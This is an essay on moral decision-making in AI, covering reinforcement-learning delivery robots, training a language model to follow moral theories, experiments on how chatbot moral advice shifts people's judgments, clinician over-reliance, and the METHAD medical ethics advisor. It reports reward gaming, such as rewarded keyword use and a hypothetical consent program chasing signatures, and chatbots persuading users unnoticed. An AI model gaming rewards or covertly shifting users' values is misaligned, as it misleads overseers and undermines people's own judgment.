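Baum and colleagues published their design for a reason-based delivery robot without experiments. Lisa Dargasz, one of the designers, built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river on a seven-by-seven grid. One person also crosses the bridge, and another walks along the far shore and falls into the water at a dangerous spot. If the robot steps onto an occupied bridge square, it pushes the person there into the water. Anyone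 in the water drowns after a set number of steps unless the robot pulls them out, and the robot cannot see how much time is left.

The robot needs two default rules, one against pushing people off the bridge and one for rescuing people in the water, with priority for the rescue. Trial and reward play no part in learning these rules. They only teach the robot how to carry them out. Dargasz trained the parts one after another:

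1. The rescue network practised for 3,000 episodes and earned a reward once nobody was left in the water.
2. The delivery network also practised for 3,000 episodes, with a reward for reaching the destination.
3. A third network, which serves as the guard, practised on 30,000 random positions. It learned to find the action most likely to push somebody off the bridge. The guard blocks an action if the network's estimate exceeds 0.8.
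4. The moral advisor then gave case-based feedback for 100 episodes, from which the robot learned the two rules and their order.

The rescue network takes control when somebody is in the water. If people are only on the bridge, the delivery network stays in control and the guard blocks any step that would push them. When the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty not to push, rescue takes priority and the robot may push someone.

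Dargasz ran 1,000 test episodes, and the robot delivered the package in all of them. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue every time. It broke the no-pushing rule in 44 episodes, the same number in which it had detected a conflict of duties. The matching counts suggest that the robot pushed people only when the advisor's priority required it, and the guard's estimates support this.

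However, the moral advisor was a program. Dargasz had written both rules and their order into it, and the simulation labelled every morally relevant fact correctly. The experiment therefore shows that one program can recover a small reason theory from the verdicts of another program that already contains it. Human advisors would be slower and less consistent, and might disagree about whom to save.

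Even with the right rules, the robot did not carry out its duties as the advisor expected. The advisor expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, or to stand still if it was already there. The guard's network had lost reward only for pushing people, so the robot learned to follow them closely across the bridge without touching them. The advisor also expected it to rescue first whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network sent it to whoever was nearest. In one scene, the robot pushed somebody in on its way to a drowning person, then rescued the one it had just pushed. The advisor kept objecting, but the robot ignored the objections because it already had the rules they referred to.

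This gap between a duty and its reward would be serious in a hospital. A program might have the rule "make sure the patient understands" but be rewarded for each signed form saying that she does. It could become very good at obtaining signatures without making sure that patients understand, and its reason theory would still look faultless.

Training the task and the ethics separately can also leave the robot unable to do its task. In a version with two bridges, a person stood permanently on the left one. Dargasz trained the delivery network without the guard, and it learned to cross the left bridge because that was the shortest way. Once she switched the guard on, the robot kept trying to step onto the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When she trained the network with the guard already running, it learned to use the other bridge and delivered every time.

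### The weighted robot does better, until the bridge changes

For comparison, Dargasz trained a robot with a single network on a weighted reward, using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always began in the same position, but covering every position required 3.56, because a robot one step from its destination needs a strong incentive to turn back for somebody in the water. Dargasz used 3.45, slightly below that minimum, so the method's guarantee did not strictly apply.

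It still did very well: in 1,000 episodes it made every delivery, rescued the person in all 874 episodes where somebody fell in, and pushed nobody. The difference in rescues matters less than it seems, because neither robot left anyone to drown. The reason-based robot often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before the person on the shore had fallen in, while the weighted robot had learned where the fall would happen and waited there.

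The difference in pushes arose when the bridge was occupied and somebody was drowning. The weighted robot waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because the robot had in effect learned the drowning time, a detail of this simulation that nobody would know beside a real river. An advisor without that knowledge could reasonably say "go at once". Her point is fair, but waiting is also what most people would want from someone who did know there was time. Whether the robot had learned a bad lesson depends on what happens outside this simulation.

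Dargasz tested this by changing the map without retraining either robot:

| Change | Reason-based robot | Weighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous spot moves from the shore to a bridge | 99 rescues; somebody in the water in 396 episodes | 61 rescues; somebody in the water in 791 episodes |
| The person blocking the left bridge moves to the right one | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes |

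Both robots failed badly, but the one with separate parts was easier to repair. After the dangerous spot moved, Dargasz replaced only its rescue network, and it rescued people reliably again. For the weighted robot, she had to calculate a new weight and train a new network from the beginning. The blocked bridge took more work to fix, even with separate parts. A new guard stopped the pushing, but the robot then made only 586 deliveries until she retrained the delivery network too.

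The 438 pushes are the most worrying result in the thesis. The robot detected no conflict of duties in any of those episodes. Its rule against pushing people was in force, but its guard was a neural network that had never been trained with anyone standing on the right bridge. An inspector reading the robot's reasoning would have found a correct obligation not to push, even though the robot pushed somebody in more than 40% of episodes.

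Dargasz also made the original simulation random, so that a collision pushed somebody in half the time. She started the reason-based robot in the dilemma 1,000 times at each of three risks of drowning:

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot hurried to the rescue every time. Dargasz counts this consistency in its favour, because a change from 10 to 11 per cent has no moral importance and should not suddenly change what a robot does. A robot trained on a weighted reward might switch its behaviour at some arbitrary point. But the reason-based robot does not respond to important changes either. At 30 per cent it kept hurrying to the rescue, even though it pushed a person off the bridge in almost half the runs and failed in most of its rescues.

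Waiting might have been better even at 10 per cent. If one step's delay had been enough to clear the bridge, as it was before, successful rescues would have dropped from about 76 to about 68 in 100, and nobody would have gone into the water from the bridge. An advisor who saw those figures might well reverse the priority. Dargasz acknowledges that the robot's insensitivity to probable consequences is a significant limitation. She did not test the weighted robot under random conditions, so nobody knows whether it would have handled them better.

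On a larger map of nine by nine squares, with three bridges and four people, the reason-based robot made all its deliveries and 568 rescues in 577 episodes where somebody was in the water. All 40 of its pushes again coincided with conflicts between duties. The ethical weight could not be calculated within a two-hour limit. A designer could instead pick a very large weight, but would have no proof that it was large enough.

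Both robots were also stricter than most people would require. In another test, somebody was in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the robot could have delivered its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route. Both robots took the shortest path to the person. A small delay seems permissible when the person is safe, and doctors who were this strict could never finish a ward round while any patient had an unanswered question.

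### Rewards from judging agents

A designer can keep moral rules readable and still let a program learn from reward. Rémy Chaput and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021), combined two kinds of agent in a simulated electricity grid. Learning agents decide how to use and share energy. Judging agents, each with its own moral point of view, apply written rules to those actions, and their judgments become the reward. The learning agents adapted to the rules, including when the rules changed over time.

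The setting is more realistic than most. Vishwanath and colleagues found only two moderately sophisticated simulations among the examples they reviewed, one of an electricity grid and one of financial markets. They also found that research teams rarely shared test settings and generally compared an ethical program with one that made no attempt at ethics and was therefore easy to outperform.

Judging agents are easier to correct than a hand-made reward, because a regulator who thinks the grid treats poor households badly can find the rule responsible and edit it. But a judging agent lowers the reward only after a forbidden action has happened, whereas a guard stops the action, so the learning agent has to take some wrong actions to find out that they are wrong. The agent also learns an ordinary policy, which does not contain the judges' reasons. If one judge approves of an action and another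 condemns it, a single combined reward may be the same as for an action that neither judge minded.

### Training a language model to follow a moral theory

Language models can learn from moral rewards too. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) write that earlier attempts mostly used games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used written dilemmas instead, starting with 680 in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which action each of three moral theories would support: utilitarianism (produce the most good), deontology (fulfil your obligations) and virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would). The theories did not all support the same action in 171 of the dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing.

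A separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained for each theory. Each copy wrote four answers at a time to a dilemma, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

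| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The model clearly applied some of what it learned to dilemmas it had not seen, but it is hard to say how much because the scores are not percentages of answers. An and Du first measure how often the model's choices fit each theory, then convert the three results into scores that add up to 1. A setting in the conversion, called the temperature, can magnify differences. At a temperature of 1, no model could score above about 0.58, so they must have used a lower one, which makes modest shifts look large. They also report the best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its final score was lower than the one in the table.

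An and Du meant the points for vocabulary to encourage reasoning in the style of the theory, and capped them so that they could not make up for a wrong choice. The cap works, because a wrong answer full of the right words earns only 1 point, compared with 3 for a right answer with none of them. But seven suitable words raise a right answer from 3 points to 5, whether or not they had anything to do with the choice. This is a bad incentive for a system that has to explain itself, because it rewards a model for sounding like a utilitarian, and a clinician could easily mistake the vocabulary for the reason behind the choice.

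A model can also score highly and give bad advice. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the answer labelled utilitarian is to kill him. The laws of war forbid that, and many utilitarians would reject it too. The model learned one language model's interpretation of what each theory implies, and neither the reward nor the test could show whether that interpretation was sound.

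### Why experience is a weak moral teacher

Moral consequences often arrive long after the decision. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. Dargasz used 0.9, at which a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent of its value. At the 0.99 that Singh and colleagues used, it keeps about 60 per cent. A higher factor gives late outcomes more weight, but it doesn't show which decision caused them. If the woman who refused to have her gangrenous foot amputated changes her mind and survives, she might be grateful next month and bitter in two years. By then dozens of people will have influenced how she feels, and a program that advised her surgeon on one evening could not measure what its advice had contributed.

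A program that learns moral behaviour by trial makes mistakes that hurt people, and it needs many trials. Dargasz's guard practised on 30,000 positions, and Singh and colleagues' agents took a billion steps in each training run. Nobody could let software override thousands of patients' refusals to find out which patients would later regret it. Developers therefore train programs in simulations, where they can learn only the consequences that someone included. Such lessons may transfer poorly to a real ward, which differs from its simulation in many ways, as suggested by the robots that failed when just one person moved to another bridge.

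More time and better simulators would ease both of these problems but not the third, which is that a good outcome does not show that the act was right. A program rewarded for survival would record a success if the surgeon amputated despite the woman's competent refusal and she lived, and a failure if he respected her refusal and she died. After enough such cases, it would learn to recommend surgery whatever patients said. Its designer could prevent this with a heavy penalty for overriding a competent refusal, but would have to know before the first trial that overriding it was wrong. Experience could still teach the program much about how to fulfil the duty to respect such refusals, such as which questions reveal that a patient has misunderstood her prognosis.

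## What explanations and moral advice do to the people who decide

When a patient refuses an amputation, a surgeon who consults a decision-support system might follow bad advice because it sounds sensible, or ignore good advice because it came from a machine. Testing the software alone would not detect either failure. Psychologists have studied both, mostly with volunteers who judged imaginary dilemmas.

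### Advice about a runaway trolley

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT in half the conditions and to a moral advisor in the other half.

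The advice moved people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them must have been mistaken, because the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read.

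One possible explanation is that ChatGPT gave persuasive reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on the bridge version with 1,269 people by deleting the argument from half the answers, which left only the recommendation. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Study | Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
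|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% |
| First | Moral advisor, with argument | 72% | 17% |
| Second | ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Second | ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Second | Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Second | Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a choice between two bad options welcome any advice as an easy way out. If that is right, a hospital can't assume its staff will catch bad moral advice just because the software shows reasons for it.

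Neither study had a group that received no advice, so they show how much people given opposite advice differed, but not how far the advice moved anyone from their own view. The first study analysed only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. These people had presumably paid more attention to the advice than the others, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller. The participants also had nothing at stake and spent about five minutes on the task. A surgeon deciding about a real patient might read an argument more critically.

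Later work shows some limits to the effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more easily influenced. Trust in AI made no difference, so a hospital can't count on staff who distrust AI to resist its advice.

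People do say they would rather have moral advice from a human. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Among people who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6 per cent preferred a human expert to an AI. In a second group, which read advice from both Appiah and GPT-4 with the sources labelled, 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's. Without the labels, 46.3 per cent did. In a pilot, a small panel of academics and clergy also showed no clear preference for Appiah's advice. But all these people judged how useful the advice was, and advice can seem useful and still be wrong. *A moral Turing test* (2026) likewise found that people agreed more with a justification when they believed a human had written it, regardless of who had. Labelling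 a recommendation as machine-made may therefore make it slightly less appealing, but it offers only weak protection against bad advice.

### Conversations with lasting effects

Hospital staff would consult an adviser many times, so its influence might build up. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

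In half the dilemmas, harming someone produces the best overall outcome, and in the other half it doesn't. This allows researchers to estimate two tendencies separately. Let *U* be the chance that consequences settle a person's answer, and *D* the chance that the person rejects the harm when consequences don't settle it. Then:

share of harms rejected when harm does not pay = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

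share of harms rejected when harm pays = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Someone who rejects nine of ten harms that don't improve the overall outcome and six of ten that do has *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for and left the other about the same. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based tendency and 0.98 on the consequence-based one. These differences are large for conversations that averaged only about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, they had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

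Lyu and colleagues interpret this as people internalizing the chatbots' principles, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, offers some evidence of a broader change. After the discussions, people rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including assisted dying, mandatory vaccination and government surveillance. Talking to the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based tendency, and a statistical model linked this to lower willingness to vote for all 11. The model showed no such link for the other chatbot. It cannot rule out other causes of the link, and because people rated the policies straight after the conversations, the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

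A chatbot can also push the same person in opposite directions on different questions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The chatbot tried to lower each rating above five and raise each rating below five.

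| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, but ratings might have moved that way without persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Average ratings stayed steady after conversations on neutral topics, but those averages were already near the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is only indirect evidence, since a person can notice persuasion and still like the persuader.

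A change of moral opinion can be an improvement. A surgeon who learned from an adviser to check for delirium before accepting a refusal of treatment would be a better surgeon. Good colleagues change people's minds too, but they disagree with one another, so their influences partly cancel out. A single program used throughout a hospital would push everyone in the same direction, even if its developers had not intended it.

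### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Developers often want to know how many users accept a system's recommendations. Suppose two surgeons each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each choice has only two options:

| Advice | Surgeon's response | Result | First surgeon | Second surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Good decision | 80 | 60 |
| Right | Rejects it | Under-reliance | 0 | 20 |
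| Wrong | Follows it | Over-reliance | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Good decision | 20 | 0 |

Both surgeons agree with the system 80 times, but the first makes 100 good decisions and the second makes only 60. The second would have done better by following the system every time. A hospital that wants staff to rely on the system appropriately should therefore measure separately how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

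Researchers can measure the second rate only if they include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that tested only cases where the advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. In such a study, a participant who followed the advice without thinking would get a perfect score.

Trolley experiments can't fill in this table either, because people disagree about whether pushing the stranger is right. A test of moral advice could include deliberate mistakes that nearly every clinician would recognize, such as advice to accept a patient's refusal without taking the patient's delirium into account. Until someone runs such tests on a large scale, the best evidence on over-reliance comes from medical diagnosis, where experts can usually establish the right answer.

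### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* showed that explanations may not help at all when a system is biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An AI model gave its own rating, and 226 of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced that rating.

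Without help from a model, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Jabbour and colleagues also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

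The heatmaps indicated what the biased model was using, so even a faithful explanation can fail. A clinician has to realize that a highlighted bone means the model is reacting to age, and then that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject. Heatmaps have given mixed results elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, but adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5, not a significant gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, although only 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

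Language models can generate written explanations for their advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4: one group got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

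| Advice | Accuracy compared with no advice | How often doctors followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

This is the most encouraging result for explanations, but part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65 per cent when it ranked five, counting only the first on the list. Step-by-step reasoning still had the best results in an analysis that adjusted for these differences, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Doctors also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the study does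 not show that reasoning made them better at rejecting errors. There were only 20 cases, so GPT-4 can have been wrong in only four of them when it reasoned step by step.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Training in AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose answers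 had none.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians who took part, those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

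Reliance on software may differ between real wards and these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist, detected no change in doctors' decisions, based on their clinical notes. Doctors seeing a real patient have other sources of information and may depend less on software.

### Designs meant to make people think

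Krügel and colleagues suggested in 2023 that chatbots should ideally decline to take a moral position and give arguments on both sides, but they did not test this. The closest comparison here is Spitzer and colleagues' ranked list, and the result is discouraging, because doctors who saw several possibilities were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion. But that list told them which diagnosis was most likely. If an adviser set out the cases for accepting the woman's refusal and for returning in the morning without ranking them, the surgeon would have no top-ranked option to follow, though she might pick whichever side was better written.

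The surgeon could instead record her own judgment before seeing any advice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people in Japan judge both trolley dilemmas, then showed them an argument from ChatGPT against each judgment. Afterwards, 32 per cent reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37 per cent in the footbridge dilemma. People who commit to an answer first can therefore still be swayed by advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, and none that reconsidered without advice, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

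The people who changed their minds had tended to be less confident or to find the judgment harder. That could be sensible, since someone who is unsure has more reason to listen. But older people with lower cognitive test scores were also more likely to reverse their judgment in the footbridge dilemma, which suggests that some changed their minds because they couldn't easily answer the argument. General trust in AI again made no difference. Even if recording a first judgment doesn't improve the final one, it lets a hospital see when advice changed a decision, and whether for better or worse. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether a surgeon who agrees with the software was persuaded by it or already held that view.

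Some philosophers would prefer an adviser that asks questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) sets out their case that such software should help people examine their assumptions and reason independently, not act as a moral authority. For the woman refusing the amputation, it might ask, "What does she think will happen if she keeps the foot?" That question could reveal a misunderstanding without telling the surgeon what to do. The approach is still largely untested in trials, and questions can be loaded, such as "Would you want to explain her death to her son?" Lyu and colleagues' chatbots shifted people's moral tendencies through discussion, so a questioning adviser could probably do the same.

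Warnings have better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which helped. The traffic light gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reason to be careful. A second opinion helps with diagnosis if the other models tend to make different mistakes. But models trained on similar texts might share a moral bias, and a green light on moral advice would then mean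 only that they agreed.

### Responsibility and moral skill

Professional bodies hold that the clinician remains responsible whatever the software recommends. According to Mondaq, the Medical Council of Ireland stated on 21 October 2025 that doctors still answer for the clinical decisions they make, and that they should rely in the end on what they themselves have thought through and judged. The Council also said doctors should keep comprehensive records and tell patients when AI is involved in their care. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses in the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) likewise holds that responsible use of AI rests with the nurse.

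This settles who must answer for a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the decision came from that person's own judgment. Most participants in the first ChatGPT study believed their judgment was their own. A surgeon could sincerely accept responsibility for a choice and still not know that she would have chosen differently without the software.

Critics of moral advisers fear that people who use them will also stop feeling responsible. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) explains that people who see an outcome as someone else's doing are often more willing to tolerate harm, and may excuse themselves by saying that "the system decided". The other fear is that users will lose the skill of moral judgment. A doctor learns to tell a considered refusal from a frightened one by talking to many patients and sometimes getting it wrong. If software always tells her which it is, she may never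 learn. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced readers were the worst at resisting bad advice, so a tool that prevented doctors from gaining experience could weaken the main safeguard against its own errors. This loss of skill is plausible, but the experiments on moral advice followed people for two weeks at most, far too short a time to detect it.

Defenders of such tools reply that unaided moral judgment isn't very good either. Krügel and colleagues accept that people can reach contradictory verdicts on the same problem when it is described in irrelevantly different ways. A surgeon deciding at midnight, with two other patients waiting, may not think of the woman's sedative. Some theorists expect artificial advisers to be more consistent and impartial. Early ChatGPT was inconsistent and did not detect its inconsistency. A program with written rules would at least treat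 identical cases alike, but it would also repeat any mistake in those rules every time.

The reply is a better argument for software that supplies facts than for software that recommends a decision. Hurried people overlook things, and a reminder about the sedative would help the surgeon with that while leaving her to weigh the refusal herself. She could also check the reminder against the chart, which she couldn't do with a recommendation to override the refusal.

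## Systems tried in medicine

Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, at the Technical University of Munich and describe how they did so in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). It gives recommendations that a surgeon can't check against a chart. MedEthEx dealt only with refused treatment, but METHAD also covers consent in children, advance directives, futile treatment and several other kinds of dilemma. In each case, it recommends only whether staff should carry out, or continue, a particular treatment. For the woman with the gangrenous foot, it could advise for or against amputation but could not suggest talking to her again in the morning, which is often the best advice.

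### From principles to numbers

The user answers up to twenty questions, alone or with the patient. They start with the patient's health and what would probably happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life can mean little to one patient and a great deal to another. The rest follow three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles:

| Principle | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Beneficence (promote the patient's welfare) | Expected gains in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and which of the two the patient cares about more |
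| Non-maleficence (do no harm) | Possible losses in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and how willing the patient is to take the risk |
| Respect for autonomy | Whether the patient is an adult, her capacity to decide on a four-level scale, and what she wants. If she lacks capacity, how well an advance directive fits the situation, or how well a surrogate knows her wishes |

If nobody knows what the patient wants, METHAD should rely on benefit and harm alone. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice, because theories of fair distribution conflict and countries apply different ones. METHAD therefore can't be used to decide who should get the last intensive-care bed.

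Several of these numbers are moral judgments. Meier and colleagues warn that people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. If the surgeon assumes that life after an amputation is miserable, she will enter a large loss in quality of life, which makes METHAD less likely to recommend the operation. The choice between "moderately capable" and "fully capable" may also decide the case, and the program cannot check which is right.

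### How the map reaches a recommendation

METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which people have given each node a meaning. One node stands for autonomy, for example, and another for the final recommendation. Weighted connections link the nodes, so that one node raises another if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections, which is tiny compared with a modern neural network.

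At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the weights. An S-shaped function *f* then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

new value of node *i* = *f*( Σ *w*ⱼᵢ × value of node *j* )

A common choice is *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, then reports the value of the recommendation node, which ranges from strong opposition to the treatment near 0 to strong support near 1. This value measures the strength of the recommendation, not the probability that it is right.

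In one published example, a competent patient refuses a low-risk, life-saving treatment. The recommendation to treat first rises sharply because the benefit is so large, then falls as his capacity to decide takes effect, and METHAD ends by advising against treatment. A much smaller map with invented weights behaves the same way. In this map, "large benefit" and "competent refusal" are fixed at 1, and every other node starts at 0. The benefit raises beneficence, while the refusal raises autonomy, which then raises a node called "follow the refusal". Each of these three links has a weight of 3. The recommendation to treat receives +4 from beneficence and −6 from "follow the refusal".

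| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow the refusal | Recommendation to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

At step 2 the benefit fully affects the recommendation, but the refusal doesn't yet, because its effect has to pass through one more node. By step 3 it does, and the map settles at 0.13. Meier and colleagues present graphs of this process to show how METHAD weighs the principles. The final values do show that, but the rise and fall in this small map depend on how many nodes lie between an input and the output, so a clinician would be wrong to read the spike as hesitation.

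### Learning from 69 cases

Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose the weights rather than setting them by hand. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the right answers. It combines these into a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

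The answers METHAD was trained to treat as correct came from casebooks of problems brought before clinical ethics committees. Meier and colleagues decided against using court judgments because law and ethics sometimes diverge, and against public surveys because they thought them too crude for such detailed cases. Many of the casebooks included a suggested solution. Where one didn't, the team's own ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. METHAD therefore learned to imitate committees and, in part, these ethicists' predictions of what committees would decide.

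The collection held only 69 cases. The team added copies of these cases, each with a single value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered. They trained ten models on each of three different splits of the data, using two thirds for training and the rest for testing.

| Type of case | Cases | Average error on unseen cases | Agreement with ethicists on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
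| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.30 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 0.23 | 75% |

On the cases it had trained on, METHAD's average error was 0.11 and its agreement with the ethicists was 92 per cent. Agreement means only that both scores were on the same side of 0.5, so an output of 0.55 agrees with a verdict of 1.0, while 0.45 disagrees with 0.6. Three mental health cases are too few to show anything. The 60 per cent result for futile treatment is more concerning because it is not much better than tossing a coin.

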